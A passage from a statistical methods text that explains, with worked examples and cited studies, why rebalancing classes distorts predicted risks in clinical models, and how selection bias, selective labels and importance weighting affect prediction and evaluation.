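An analyst who wants higher sensitivity can lower the classification threshold instead of rebalancing the data. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues showed this with data on 3,369 premenopausal women with ovarian tumours, 20% of which were malignant. At a threshold of 50%, logistic regression on the original data had a sensitivity of 31% and a specificity of 96%. The researchers compared lowering the threshold to 19.2%, the share of malignant tumours in the training data, with balancing the data and keeping the threshold at 50%. Both approaches gave sensitivities between 69% and 75% and specificities between 74% and 78%.

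### The odds formula

The two approaches agree because random resampling changes every patient's odds by the same factor. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a person with features x is sick are

P(Y = 1 | x) / P(Y = 0 | x) = [π/(1 − π)] × [p(x | Y = 1) / p(x | Y = 0)],

where π is the prevalence. Undersampling and oversampling change the numbers of sick and healthy people in the data, but the sick look as they did before, and so do the healthy. Only the first factor changes. If resampling raises the prevalence in the training data from π to τ, a model that learns the new data correctly reports

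new odds = true odds × [τ/(1 − τ)] × [(1 − π)/π].

At a prevalence of 2%, balancing the classes multiplies the predicted odds by 49. A true risk of 5% has odds of 0.053, which become 2.58, a predicted risk of 72%. Milder rebalancing distorts the risks less, but still severely.

| True risk | Reported after raising 2% to 10% | Reported after raising 2% to 20% | Reported after raising 2% to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
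| 1% | 5% | 11% | 33% |
| 2% | 10% | 20% | 50% |
| 5% | 22% | 39% | 72% |
| 11% | 40% | 60% | 86% |
| 30% | 70% | 84% | 95% |

The order of the patients is the same in every column, so the problem doesn't show up in the AUC. For the invented disease, the balanced model predicts a risk of 86% for carriers of the blood marker and 33% for everyone else. The average prediction is 38%, in a population where 2% are sick. Doctors who treat patients with a predicted risk above 15% would treat everybody, for a net benefit of −0.15.

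The same formula covers class weights in logistic regression, because a weight of 49 has the same effect on the fit as 49 copies.

After balancing, a reported risk of 50% always corresponds to a true risk equal to the prevalence. If the prevalence is 2%, classifying at 50% on balanced data is therefore the same as classifying at 2% on the original data. That threshold implies that the benefit of a needed treatment is 49 times the harm of a needless one. Doctors might accept that ratio for some diseases, but here it follows from the prevalence, without anyone having considered the harms.

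An analyst who knows both prevalences can reverse the distortion:

true odds = reported odds × [π/(1 − π)] × [(1 − τ)/τ].

For a reported 72%, dividing the odds of 2.58 by 49 gives odds of 0.053, which is again a probability of 5%. *Understanding random resampling techniques for class imbalance correction* (Piccininni, Wechsung and colleagues, 2024) derives the relation formally and proposes a correction of this kind. The paper tests it in simulations and on data from the International Stroke Trial, with logistic regression and tree-based models. Models with the correction were generally better calibrated than the balanced models and ranked patients equally well. The correction depends on π, which must be the prevalence among the people on whom doctors will use the model.

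### The formula compared with trained models

Balancing should produce a calibration intercept of about −ln[(1 − π)/π], where π is the outcome's prevalence. This gives −0.85 at a prevalence of 30%, −2.20 at 10% and −4.60 at 1%. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues used these three prevalences in their full simulation, which had 24 scenarios with 2,500 or 5,000 training records and 3 to 24 features. They fitted ordinary and ridge logistic regression to 2,000 datasets per scenario. After undersampling, oversampling or SMOTE, the median intercepts were −0.7 or lower at 30% prevalence, −2.1 or lower at 10% and −4.5 or lower at 1%. Without balancing, they were between −0.05 and 0.03. Balancing never raised the median AUC.

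In the ovarian cancer data, balancing moved the calibration intercept from about 0.05 to between −1.32 and −1.50, close to the −1.44 given by the formula. Because the balanced models overestimated risk, using them would lead to too many women being sent to specialist surgery. At thresholds of 30% or more, these models had a negative net benefit.

In *Tipping the Balance*, Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest test on real patients. They used ten clinical datasets covering 605,842 patients and invited the developers of several published models to retrain them, changing only the class ratio of the training data. The held-out test data kept their original ratio. Oversampling lowered the AUC by a median of 0.002 and SMOTE by 0.01, while undersampling made no significant difference. Brier scores rose by a median of 0.029 to 0.080, depending on the method.

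The table compares the formula with the intercepts reported for some of the models. XGBoost builds a sequence of decision trees, and AutoGluon is software that automatically combines several types of model.

| Outcome and model | Prevalence | Formula | Oversampling | Undersampling | SMOTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes in Pima women, logistic regression | 34.9% | −0.62 | −0.61 | −0.63 | −0.67 |
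| High ketones, logistic regression | 21.6% | −1.29 | −1.32 | −1.38 | −1.27 |
| Self-reported diabetes, neural network | 13.9% | −1.82 | −1.71 | −1.83 | −1.47 |
| Coronary disease, logistic regression | 11.1% | −2.08 | −2.08 | −2.12 | −2.05 |
| Survival of sepsis, boosted trees | 92.6% | 2.53 | 2.53 | 2.54 | 2.54 |
| Undiagnosed diabetes, XGBoost | 4.0% | −3.18 | −3.27 | −3.42 | −1.81 |
| Undiagnosed diabetes, AutoGluon | 4.0% | −3.18 | −1.36 | −3.51 | −2.04 |

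For coronary disease, the formula and the oversampled model agree to two decimals. The AUC stayed at 0.76, but the Brier score rose from 0.089 to 0.201, about twice the 0.099 that results from giving every patient the average risk. The sepsis model predicts survival, and balancing made survivors look rarer than they are. The model therefore underestimated the chance of surviving, which is why the sepsis intercepts are positive.

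Two of the datasets contain anomalies. For cardiovascular death, logistic regression on the supposedly original data had an intercept of −3.30 and a Brier score of 0.201, whereas predicting the prevalence for everyone would score about 0.03. The study gives this prevalence as 3.2% in one place and 2.7% in another, and the formula gives intercepts of −3.41 and −3.58 for these values. The baseline model therefore seems to have been balanced already, perhaps with class weights in the original code, and oversampling hardly changed its intercept (−3.29).

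The other anomaly concerns weekly episodes of low blood sugar, which had a stated prevalence of 9.6%. Balancing should have given an intercept of −2.24, but XGBoost's was only −1.00 after oversampling. The unbalanced model seemed well calibrated, yet its Brier score of 0.138 was worse than the 0.087 obtained by predicting 9.6% for everyone. Both figures would make sense if the outcome was much more common than 9.6% in the data the researchers used.

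### Where the formula fails

The bottom two rows of the table are different. An XGBoost model trained after SMOTE had an intercept of −1.81, so when it predicted a risk of 50%, the patient's actual risk was about 14%. The inverse formula would have changed the 50% to 4%, which is too low.

SMOTE breaks the formula's assumption that sick patients have the same mix of features before and after resampling. It places artificial patients between real ones, so the artificial group is less spread out. If SMOTE paired patients at random instead of with neighbours, the variance of each feature among the artificial patients would be only two-thirds of the original. Interpolation can also give a yes-or-no feature, coded 0 or 1, a value such as 0.3, which no real patient has. A flexible model can learn to recognise these impossible patients and assign the extra risk mainly to them, which may be why XGBoost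 overestimated real patients' risks less after SMOTE than after oversampling. Across five datasets, *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (Liu, 2026) likewise found that the inverse formula corrected predicted probabilities after undersampling but not after SMOTE.

Flexible models can depart from the formula even when rebalancing only duplicates existing cases. A random forest often grows its trees until every leaf contains a single class, so copying the sick people in a leaf or giving them more weight doesn't change the leaf's prediction. This probably explains why class weights raised the average ECE only from 0.052 to 0.058 in Liu's tests of random forests and boosted trees. Liu infers that altering the data harms calibration but rebalancing the objective doesn't. That can't be true in general, since weights and copies are equivalent in logistic regression.

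Under the formula, the calibration slope should also stay the same, but it often changes. In *The harms of class imbalance corrections for machine learning based prediction models*, Carriero, Luijken and colleagues (2024) tested six algorithms, each with no balancing and with four balancing methods, for a total of 30 models. They ran 18 scenarios with 2,000 datasets each, varying the prevalence, the number of features and the sample size (half, equal to or double the recommended minimum). The table gives median results for four algorithms at 2% prevalence, with 8 features and 1,797 records. The support vector machine could draw a curved boundary between the classes.

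| Model | Measure | No balancing | Undersampling | Oversampling | SMOTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | AUC | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| | Slope | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| Support vector machine | AUC | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| | Slope | 1.41 | 0.96 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Random forest | AUC | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| | Slope | 0.63 | 1.18 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| XGBoost | AUC | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
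| | Slope | 0.84 | 0.52 | 0.25 | 0.22 |

Undersampling leaves about 36 sick and 36 healthy people in these datasets, so few that logistic regression overfits. Oversampling keeps all the data but can distort the tuning. The researchers balanced the data before choosing the settings of three of these algorithms by cross-validation, so copies of the same patient could appear in both the data used for fitting and the data used for checking. This makes settings that let a model memorise patients look better than they are. The slope of 0.14 for the oversampled support vector machine means that when the model gives one patient ten times the odds of another, the true odds differ by a factor of only about 1.4.

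### Reported gains in ranking

Some studies do find that balancing improves discrimination, which would be a better reason to balance than accuracy. Welvaars, Oosterhoff and colleagues (2023) report the largest gains in *Implications of resampling data to address the class imbalance problem (IRCIP)*. They predicted which of 7,570 urology patients at a Dutch hospital would return unplanned within 30 days, as about 10% did. They report that the AUC of a random forest rose from 0.82 to 0.93 with SMOTE and to 0.96 with ADASYN, a related method, and that a neural network's AUC rose from 0.74 to 0.93 with either.

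They state that they resampled only the training data, but their results suggest that they calculated the scores on resampled data. They describe using five-fold cross-validation "per dataset". After undersampling, logistic regression had a sensitivity of 66% and a precision of 70%, so 70% of the patients it flagged did return. If the test data were balanced, it wrongly flagged 28% of the patients who didn't return, which fits its AUC of 0.77. At the same rates among real patients, 90% of whom don't return, its precision would have been only about 21%.

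The pattern of gains also fits this explanation. When SMOTE is applied before the data are split into folds, an artificial patient can end up in the test fold while the two real patients it lies between are in the training folds, so a flexible model has trained on near-copies of a test case. Undersampling creates no near-copies, and with it the random forest's AUC rose only from 0.82 to 0.83. Intharah and colleagues estimate that 37% of applications of SMOTE make this mistake of resampling the whole dataset before splitting it.

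Carriero and colleagues tested every model on fresh data with the original prevalence, so the gains in their simulations are not an artefact of this kind. Undersampling raised the AUC of the support vector machine from 0.71 to 0.84. But logistic regression already reached 0.84 without balancing, so undersampling made up for a poor choice of model. When the researchers predicted deaths among intensive care patients, balancing helped only the support vector machine, and only slightly. The best model was a random forest trained on the original data.

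Balancing clearly improved the AUC in only one of Andersen and colleagues' ten clinical datasets. When predicting low blood sugar in intensive care, undersampling 3.7 million measurements raised a random forest's AUC from 0.88 to 0.91. But the Brier score worsened from 0.016 to 0.118, and the area under the precision–recall curve, which emphasizes how many of the flagged cases are real, fell from 0.22 to 0.19. Andersen and colleagues suggest that undersampling made majority patterns less dominant in the trees. Another possible explanation is that, without undersampling, most trees gave most patients a risk of zero, so the forest could not rank them finely. In that case, larger leaves might have raised the AUC as much without discarding any data.

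The case for balancing is stronger for complex models. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Imbalance Handling Methods in Biomedical Binary Classification*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) tested balancing methods on hospital records, medical sentences and X-rays, with 5 to 14 negative cases per positive one. They chose each model's threshold on separate validation data, so the choice of threshold alone doesn't explain their results. Their main measures were the AUC, the area under the precision–recall curve and the F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity).

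No balancing method helped logistic regression. For a random forest, class weights raised the F1 score from 0.755 to 0.770. For BERT, a pretrained language model, oversampling raised F1 from 0.743 to 0.780 but lowered the AUC from 0.970 to 0.953. Class weights raised BERT's F1 less, to 0.758, and left the AUC almost unchanged at 0.971. BERT's F1 scores varied by about 0.03 between runs, so these gains are uncertain. Undersampling and SMOTE generally made performance worse. Chen and colleagues did not measure calibration, so the effect of balancing on the predicted probabilities is unknown, even where it improved classification.

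*CLIMB* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 29 methods on 73 datasets, found that simple rebalancing often hurt classification, whereas combining many models trained on different undersampled datasets helped consistently. On the least imbalanced datasets, these combinations raised the average area under the precision–recall curve from 0.51 to 0.58–0.59. However, the baseline was a single decision tree, and each combination had 100 trees. Averaging 100 trees trained on oversampled data also gave 0.58, so much of the gain probably came from the averaging.

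### When recalibration repairs the harm

The simplest fix after balancing is to re-estimate the intercept on data with the original class ratio. This doesn't require the odds formula, so it also works when SMOTE has shifted the average risk by an unknown amount. In simulations by van den Goorbergh and colleagues, it brought the median intercepts back to between −0.07 and 0.03, except for ordinary logistic regression with 24 features after undersampling to about 25 sick and 25 healthy people, where the fit itself failed.

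A new intercept shifts every predicted log-odds by the same amount, so it can't correct a wrong slope. When Carriero and colleagues re-estimated the models' intercepts, every calibration intercept became zero but the calibration slopes did not change, including the slope of 0.14 for the oversampled support vector machine. The balanced model was then slightly better calibrated than the unbalanced one in a few cases, mainly when a support vector machine or random forest was trained on undersampled data.

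Correcting the slope takes a more flexible method. Platt scaling fits both an intercept and a slope to the model's scores, and isotonic regression fits a curve of any shape that never falls. Liu held back 30% of the training data to fit these corrections and reduced the average ECE after SMOTE from 0.061 to 0.021 with Platt scaling and 0.025 with isotonic regression. Both are better than the untreated models' 0.052.

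These figures don't show that SMOTE followed by recalibration is worth doing. SMOTE raised the average AUC from 0.850 to 0.867, but the average fell to 0.848 after Liu set aside data for Platt scaling. Recalibrating the models trained on the original data might have achieved the same ECE without SMOTE, but Liu did not test this.

Recalibration also can't restore a ranking that balancing has damaged. The AutoGluon model for undiagnosed diabetes had an AUC of 0.84 on the original data and 0.73 after SMOTE. Recalibrating the SMOTE model could make its probabilities match observed frequencies again, but they would still separate high-risk from low-risk patients less well than the original model's probabilities.

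## Selection bias: when the way data were collected distorts the model

Rebalancing deliberately changes the ratio of sick to healthy people in the training data by a factor the analyst knows. Selection bias can change this ratio by accident, and the factor is then usually unknown and may differ between types of patient.

### How selection changes the odds

Let S = 1 again mark the people whose outcomes enter the dataset. By Bayes' rule, the risk among selected people with features X is

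P(Y = 1 | X, S = 1) = P(Y = 1 | X) × P(S = 1 | Y = 1, X) / P(S = 1 | X).

The same equation holds with Y = 0 in place of Y = 1. Dividing the first version by the second cancels P(S = 1 | X) and leaves

odds among the selected = true odds × P(S = 1 | Y = 1, X) / P(S = 1 | Y = 0, X).

The last factor is the selection ratio, which is the probability that a sick person enters the data divided by the probability that a healthy person with the same features does.

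Suppose 1,000 people have the same recorded features and 100 of them are sick, a true risk of 10%. Doctors test 80% of the sick and 20% of the healthy, because the sick tend to look worse in ways that nobody records. Sick people are therefore four times as likely to be tested, which raises the odds of sickness from 1/9 in the whole group to 4/9 among the tested. Of the 260 people tested, 80 are sick, or 31%, and a model trained on those 260 records would give all 1,000 people a risk of 31%. Only 20 of the 740 untested people are sick, or 2.7%, so the model is most wrong about the people whose outcomes are missing.

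What happens to a model depends on what drives selection.

- **Recorded features.** If selection depends only on X, the selection ratio is 1 and the risk at each X is the same in the data as in the population.
- **The outcome itself.** If the sick are four times as likely to be selected as the healthy whatever their features, the ratio is 4 for everyone. This has the same effect as randomly oversampling the sick, so the ranking survives and an analyst who knows the ratio can correct the risks.
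- **Unrecorded causes.** If something outside X affects both selection and the outcome, the ratio usually differs from 1 and varies with X. Both the risks and the ranking can then be wrong.

An unrecorded cause of selection does no harm if it is unrelated to the outcome among people with the same features. For example, patients who live near a hospital may get more tests, but the ratio stays at 1 if they are no more likely to be sick than other patients with the same features.

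### When selection depends only on recorded features

In the invented population of 10,000, suppose doctors test all 1,000 carriers of the blood marker and a random 10% of everyone else. They find 110 sick carriers and 9 sick people among the 900 others. Prevalence is 6.3% among the tested and 2% in the population. But the risks are still 11% with the marker and 1% without it, so a model that learns them needs no correction.

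A model that can't represent the true pattern may still go wrong. Suppose three ages are equally common in a population, and the true risk is 5% at age 50, 5% at 60 and 30% at 70. A logistic regression is restricted so that the log-odds change by the same amount with each year of age. With unlimited records split equally among the ages, the model gives 70-year-olds a risk of 28%. If only a tenth of the tested people are 70 and the rest are split equally between the other ages, it gives them 22%, because it fits the younger people better at the expense of the older. The observed risk at each age is correct in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the model's restricted shape. Reweighting the records to match the population would raise the estimate from 22% to 28%, but not to the true 30%.

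If doctors test nobody aged 70, the same model predicts a 5% risk for 70-year-olds, and reweighting can't help because there are no records to weight. *Sample Selection Bias Correction Theory* (Cortes, Mohri and colleagues, 2008) therefore assumes that every kind of case in the population has some chance of selection. A more flexible model removes the first problem but not this one, because it too must extrapolate where it has no data.

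### How an unrecorded cause can reverse a ranking

Schubert and colleagues used a simulation to show why their ECG models ranked untested patients worse than chance. In the simulation, some cases of heart disease are detectable from the ECG and others are not. Patients may also have a warning sign, which could represent chest pain, that is not given to the model. The sign is present in 90% of patients with undetectable disease and 10% of other patients. Under the most selective policy, doctors test 90% of patients with the sign. For patients without it, the chance of being tested rises from 5% with the most normal ECG to 90% with the most abnormal.

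For the undetectable disease, this makes the selection ratio about 6 at the most normal ECG and 1 at the most abnormal, where the sign does not affect testing. When 70% of cases are undetectable, the settings give the following total risks of disease.

| Patients | Most normal ECG | Most abnormal ECG |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 35% | 56% |
| Tested | 75% | 56% |
| Untested | 14% | 56% |

A model that learned the tested patients' risks perfectly would rank patients with a normal ECG as higher risk than those with an abnormal one, even though among untested patients, those with a normal ECG are at much lower risk.

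The reversal requires both strong selection and many undetectable cases. Under the most selective policy, the AUC among untested patients fell below 0.5 once undetectable disease made up about 35–40% of all cases. Weighting the tested patients by their chance of being tested given the ECG did not prevent the reversal. Weights that also used the hidden sign prevented it, but in practice nobody would have recorded that sign.

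One remedy is to predict only the kinds of disease that the features can detect. Schubert and colleagues trained models on ECGs from a hospital in Chongqing, where every patient had undergone angiography, and applied them to untested emergency patients in the United States. Models for three types of heart attack predicted serious cardiac events within 30 days with AUCs of 0.68 to 0.71. The model for unstable angina, which can occur with a normal ECG, had an AUC of 0.31. Of the patients with the lowest tenth of its scores, 34% had an event, compared with 6% of those with the highest tenth.

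Selection may not explain all of this reversal. In the Chongqing training data, about 23% of the ECGs without unstable angina came from patients with heart attacks. The angina model may therefore have learned to give low scores to ECGs with signs of a heart attack, which would make its scores fall as danger rises even without a hidden warning sign.

### Selective labels and misleading test results

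Untested patients are an example of a wider problem called selective labels, in which an earlier decision determines whose outcomes are observed. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes the standard example, bail. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail before trial, nobody learns whether that person would have appeared in court or committed another crime, the outcomes a risk model is supposed to predict. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) gives loans and hiring as further examples, and allows the decision to depend on unrecorded features that are also related to the outcome.

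In lending, selection usually makes risks look too low. Suppose 20% of applicants with a certain income would default. Loan officers who notice other warning signs approve 80% of those who would repay and 40% of those who would default, a selection ratio of 0.5 for default. The default rate among approved applicants is then 11%, while among rejected applicants it would have been 43%. If a bank trained a model on past loans and used it to approve more people, it would therefore underestimate its losses.

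Reject inference, an old remedy in lending, fills in the missing outcomes of rejected applicants with predictions from a model fitted to approved ones. This helps only if approved and rejected applicants with the same recorded features have the same risk. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) points out that a model's average loss in the whole population can't be determined from selectively labelled data without further assumptions. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) likewise describes predictions for unlabelled cases as extrapolation, which may be wrong.

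Testing on held-out data does not reveal the problem, because the held-out cases passed through the same selection as the training cases. A model that has learned P(Y = 1 | X, S = 1) correctly will therefore look well calibrated. In the example with a true risk of 10%, about 31% of the held-out patients are sick, as the model predicts. For this reason, *Not Your Grandfather's Test Set* (Taskazan, Navratil and colleagues, 2020) treats random sampling from the cases the model will be used on as a critical assumption of ordinary testing.

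A biased test set can give misleading performance estimates even when a model predicts everyone's risk correctly. Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen (2022), in *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates*, simulated such a model, with a sensitivity and specificity of 75% in the full population. In the observed cases, both measures fell to 63% when people near the 50% threshold were more likely to have recorded outcomes, and rose to 85% when people far from it were. The selection depended only on the features, so the predicted risks were still correct, but the observed cases were harder or easier to classify than the full population.

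When selection depended on the outcome instead, sensitivity and specificity stayed at 75%, but the calibration plot was wrong. Sensitivity is calculated only from sick people and specificity only from healthy people, so including fewer of either group doesn't change them. Calibration is calculated from both groups together, so it depends on how many of each enter the data.

A model can also create selective labels after doctors start using it. Corbin and colleagues trained three models at Stanford to warn doctors when the result of a blood test was so predictable that the test was unnecessary. If doctors follow the advice, the most predictable results are never recorded, and the model looks worse than it is when evaluated on the remaining tests. In simulated use, the AUC calculated from those tests was up to 20% below the true value, a difference large enough that a hospital could abandon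 a working model.

They solve this by withholding a small random share of the warnings. If the system withholds 5%, each test that doctors order because a warning was withheld represents 20 similar tests, and counting it 20 times restores the correct AUC on average. This works because the designers set the selection probabilities. Records of past decisions by judges or doctors don't include each person's chance of being selected.

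### Why more data do not help

The selection formula doesn't contain the number of records, so collecting more of them doesn't reduce the bias. In the example, testing 260 patients gives an estimated risk of 31% with a standard error of about 3 percentage points. Testing 26,000 in the same way reduces the standard error to 0.3 points, but the estimate is still 21 points too high. An estimate from a random sample of only two people from the same group would typically be off by about as much.

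In *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)* (Meng, 2018), an exact identity describes this for averages. Let R = 1 for each of the n people in the dataset and 0 for everyone else in a population of N. Let f = n/N be the share of the population in the data, and let G be any number attached to each person, such as 1 for those who have a disease and 0 for those who do not. Then

sample mean of G − population mean of G = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ.

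Here σ is the standard deviation of G in the population and ρ is the correlation between R and G, which Meng calls the data defect correlation. The identity follows from writing the sample mean as the population average of R × G divided by the population average of R, which is f. Subtracting the population mean leaves the covariance of R and G divided by f. That covariance is ρ × σ × √(f(1 − f)), and dividing it by f gives the identity. The identity holds however people came to be included in the data, as long as the recorded values are correct.

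In a simple random sample, ρ differs from zero only by chance and is typically about 1/√N. The larger the population, the smaller ρ becomes, which is why a random sample of 1,000 is about as informative in a large country as in a small one. With selection bias, ρ need not shrink as the population grows. The effective sample size, meaning the size of a simple random sample with the same mean squared error, is then approximately

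f / [(1 − f) × ρ²].

Meng applies this to the 2016 US presidential election, using a large election survey to estimate a ρ of about −0.005 for support for Donald Trump. If all the polls together had reached 1% of eligible voters, or about 2.3 million people, their effective sample size with this ρ would have been about 400. The usual formula would give a margin of error below 0.1 percentage points, but a random sample of 400 has a margin of about 5 points.

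Suppose half the voters support Trump and 1% of all voters respond. Even a correlation as small as −0.005 between supporting Trump and responding then means that about 0.95% of Trump supporters respond and 1.05% of other voters do, a selection ratio of 0.95/1.05, or 0.90. Trump supporters therefore make up 47.5% of the respondents. Raising the response rates tenfold, to 9.5% and 10.5%, would produce 23 million responses but leave that share at 47.5%.

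Covering a large share of the population helps if selection is weak enough. Meng compares a dataset that covers 80% of a population with a random survey of 1%, of whom 60% respond. The large dataset gives the more accurate average unless its ρ is more than about 26 times that of the survey. But nobody can calculate ρ from the dataset alone, because R equals 1 for everyone in it. Estimating ρ requires the true average from an outside source, such as an election result.

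In *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake*, Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021) compared three surveys with official counts of American adults who had received a first dose of a COVID-19 vaccine.

| Survey | Typical number of responses | Overestimate in mid-May 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi-Facebook | 250,000 a week | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 a wave | 14 points |
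| Axios-Ipsos | 1,000 a wave | 4.2 points |

The smallest survey was the most accurate, and its 95% intervals included the official figure in 10 of 11 waves. The Facebook survey's intervals were too narrow to see on a graph and had almost no chance of including the official figure. That survey's effective sample size was below 10 in April 2021. Because the official counts also had errors, Bradley and colleagues repeated the analysis assuming the counts were off by up to 10%, a range based on how much officials later revised early figures.

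The design of the surveys explains part of the error. Ipsos recruited people by post from a list of addresses and gave internet access to those who lacked it, while the Facebook survey could reach only active users. People without a college degree were less likely to be vaccinated. The Facebook survey underrepresented them by nearly 20 points, and its weights did not adjust for education. But the Household Pulse weighted its responses by education and race and still overestimated vaccination by 14 points. Its respondents must therefore have differed from others with the same education and race, or some must have misreported their vaccinations.

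### From averages to prediction models

Meng describes extending the identity beyond averages as an open problem and leaves predictions for individuals to a later paper. But the identity already applies within each group with the same features, because the group's observed risk is an average of zeros and ones. A model that learns these risks also learns any selection error in them.

The Brier score of a finished model is also an average, so the identity gives the exact error in the score when the test data are biased. The identity doesn't apply directly to the AUC, which is calculated by comparing pairs of people.

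Selection can bias an average without biasing a model trained on the same data. In the marker example, testing every carrier tripled the apparent prevalence but left the risks at 11% and 1%. So when the effective sample size for one average is 400, a model trained on the same data could still be much better than one trained on 400 random records if the recorded features explain the selection. It could also be worse if an unrecorded cause reverses the ranking.

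### Correcting for unrecorded causes

When selection depends on something unrecorded, correcting for it requires assumptions that the selected data cannot confirm. An analyst can at least see how much these assumptions affect the estimate by trying several selection ratios. If 31% of the tested people in a group are sick, and sick people were 2 to 6 times as likely to be tested as healthy people, the true risk is between 7% and 18%. If the analyst cannot limit the ratio but knows that doctors tested 26% of the group, the true risk could be anywhere from 8% (if every untested person is healthy) to 82% (if they are all sick).

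The economist James Heckman proposed a more specific solution in 1979, which Cortes and colleagues call pioneering. It applies to a continuous outcome, such as a wage that researchers observe only for people who have jobs. The method uses two equations:

- a person enters the data if γ·Z + u > 0;
- the outcome is Y = β·X + ε.

Z and X are recorded features, γ and β are coefficients, and u and ε represent everything unrecorded. If u and ε have a correlation r, the average outcome among selected people is

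β·X + r × σ × φ(γ·Z)/Φ(γ·Z),

where σ is the standard deviation of ε, and φ and Φ are the normal density and cumulative distribution functions. The second term is the selection bias. Its last factor is about 1.4 for people with a 20% chance of selection and 0.2 for people with a 90% chance, because someone who enters the data against the odds probably has an unusually high u.

The analyst first estimates γ with a probit regression of selection on Z, which requires data on Z for unselected people too. The analyst then regresses Y on X and the estimated φ/Φ among the selected people. Including φ/Φ corrects the estimate of β for selection bias if the assumptions hold.

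These assumptions are strong. Both equations must have the right form, and the usual version requires u and ε to be jointly normal. In practice, the method also needs at least one feature in Z that affects selection but has no direct effect on the outcome. Distance from a hospital might work if it affects who gets tested but not who is sick. Without such a feature, only the curvature of φ/Φ distinguishes selection from the ordinary effect of X, and the estimates can be very unstable. For a yes-or-no outcome such as a disease, analysts can use a related model with two probit equations, which relies on similar assumptions.

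### A bound on the loss in the target population

Instead of correcting a model, Liu, Wang and Altman (2026), in *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models*, estimate how badly it might perform in the target population. They assume that a developer has:

- full records of the selected people, including the outcome and every variable that influenced selection;
- individual records from the target population for at least one of those selection variables, such as income;
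- the means and variances of all the other variables in the target population, but no individual records that link features to outcomes there.

Let Ũ be the selection variables with individual records from the target population and U* the remaining ones. The bound on the average loss in the target population is

average among the selected of [w(Ũ) × φ(X, Y, Ũ) × loss],

where φ is no longer the normal density but a factor defined below. The first factor,

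w(Ũ) = p(Ũ) / p(Ũ | S = 1),

is an ordinary weight that corrects for Ũ. If low-income people make up 30% of the population and 10% of the data, each of them counts three times. The other factor,

φ(X, Y, Ũ) = max over u* of p(X, Y | u*, Ũ, S = 1) / p(X, Y | Ũ, S = 1),

covers the worst case for U*. Suppose disability influenced selection, but the developer has no individual records of it from the target population. Among selected people with a given income, 5% have a certain combination of features and outcome, and the share is 8% among disabled people and 4% among others. The factor φ is then 8/5, or 1.6, as if everyone with that income in the target population were disabled.

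The bound holds because the true frequency of each combination is an average over the values of U*, and an average can't exceed the maximum. It also requires that the loss is never negative and that every combination in the population has some chance of selection. Since the method takes the maximum separately for each combination, it may assume that everyone is disabled for one combination and that nobody is for another. No real population could satisfy both assumptions, so the bound can be higher than the loss in any possible target population.

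The developer must also work out which variables belong in U*. Liu and colleagues fit a selection model whose weights make the selected data match the population's known means or variances. They keep the variables whose coefficients clearly differ from zero across bootstrap samples.

They tested the method on 255,612 participants in All of Us, an American research programme, by training models on biased subsets. They chose prediction tasks in which selection made performance noticeably worse. Within a small tolerance, the bound was at least as high as the true loss in 97% of cases, compared with 82% for the best alternative, which weights only by Ũ. The bound was on average 0.06 above the true log loss, a measure that penalises confident wrong predictions, and the excess was below 0.17 in 95% of cases. The alternative was on average only 0.01 too low, so it was closer to the true loss but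 more likely to understate it. In fully artificial data, the bound held in 90% of cases and the best alternative in 50%.

Liu and colleagues also tried the method on MIMIC-IV, a database of patients from one Boston hospital, with All of Us as the target population. For high blood pressure and type 2 diabetes, where they could calculate the true loss, the bound came close to it and did much better than the alternatives. For deaths in hospital, they had no true loss to compare it with. All of Us consists of people who chose to enrol, so the two successful tests don't show how the models would perform in the whole American population.

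The method's main weakness is that it assumes the selected data record every variable that affects selection. It can account for disability if the hospital recorded it, even when nobody has individual disability records for the wider population. It can't account for a patient's pallor or unrecorded chest pain, which made the ECG rankings fail. Small samples and very strong selection can also make the bound too low, because some combinations of features and outcome may be missing from the data.

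## Reweighting for a known shift and what it costs

When selection depends only on recorded features, an analyst can correct for it with importance weighting, which counts some training records more heavily than others so that the weighted data have the same mix of features as the target population. Suppose again that doctors test all 1,000 carriers of the blood marker and a random 900 of the other 9,000 people. Carriers make up 53% of the tested and 10% of the population, so each carrier gets a weight of 0.19 and everyone else gets 1.9. The 110 sick carriers then count as 20.9 people and the 9 other sick people as 17.1. Their combined weight is 38 out of a total of 1,900, which gives the correct prevalence of 2% instead of the 6.3% among the tested.

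### Why weighting removes the bias

Let p(x) be the share of people with features x in the training distribution and q(x) their share in the target population. The weight is w(x) = q(x)/p(x). A model's average loss in the target population is

Σ q(x) × P(y | x) × loss(x, y)

= Σ p(x) × P(y | x) × w(x) × loss(x, y),

where the sums cover all combinations of features and outcomes. The second line is the average weighted loss in the training distribution. The weighted average over the training records is therefore an unbiased estimate of the model's loss in the target population, on these premises:

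- People with the same features have the same risk in both populations. This fails if an unrecorded cause affects both selection and the outcome.
- Every kind of person in the target population has some chance of entering the training data. Otherwise p(x) is zero and no weight can help.
- The analyst knows the weights.

### What large weights cost

An unbiased estimate can still be very imprecise. In *Effects of sampling skewness of the importance-weighted risk estimator on model selection*, Kouw and Loog (2018) derive its variance for n training records as

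[E(w × loss²) − R²] / n,

where E is an average over the target population and R is the model's average loss there. For n records drawn at random from the target population, the formula is the same without w. People who are common in the target population but rare in the training data have large weights, so they add the most to the variance.

A simple summary of the cost is the effective sample size,

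(Σw)² / Σw².

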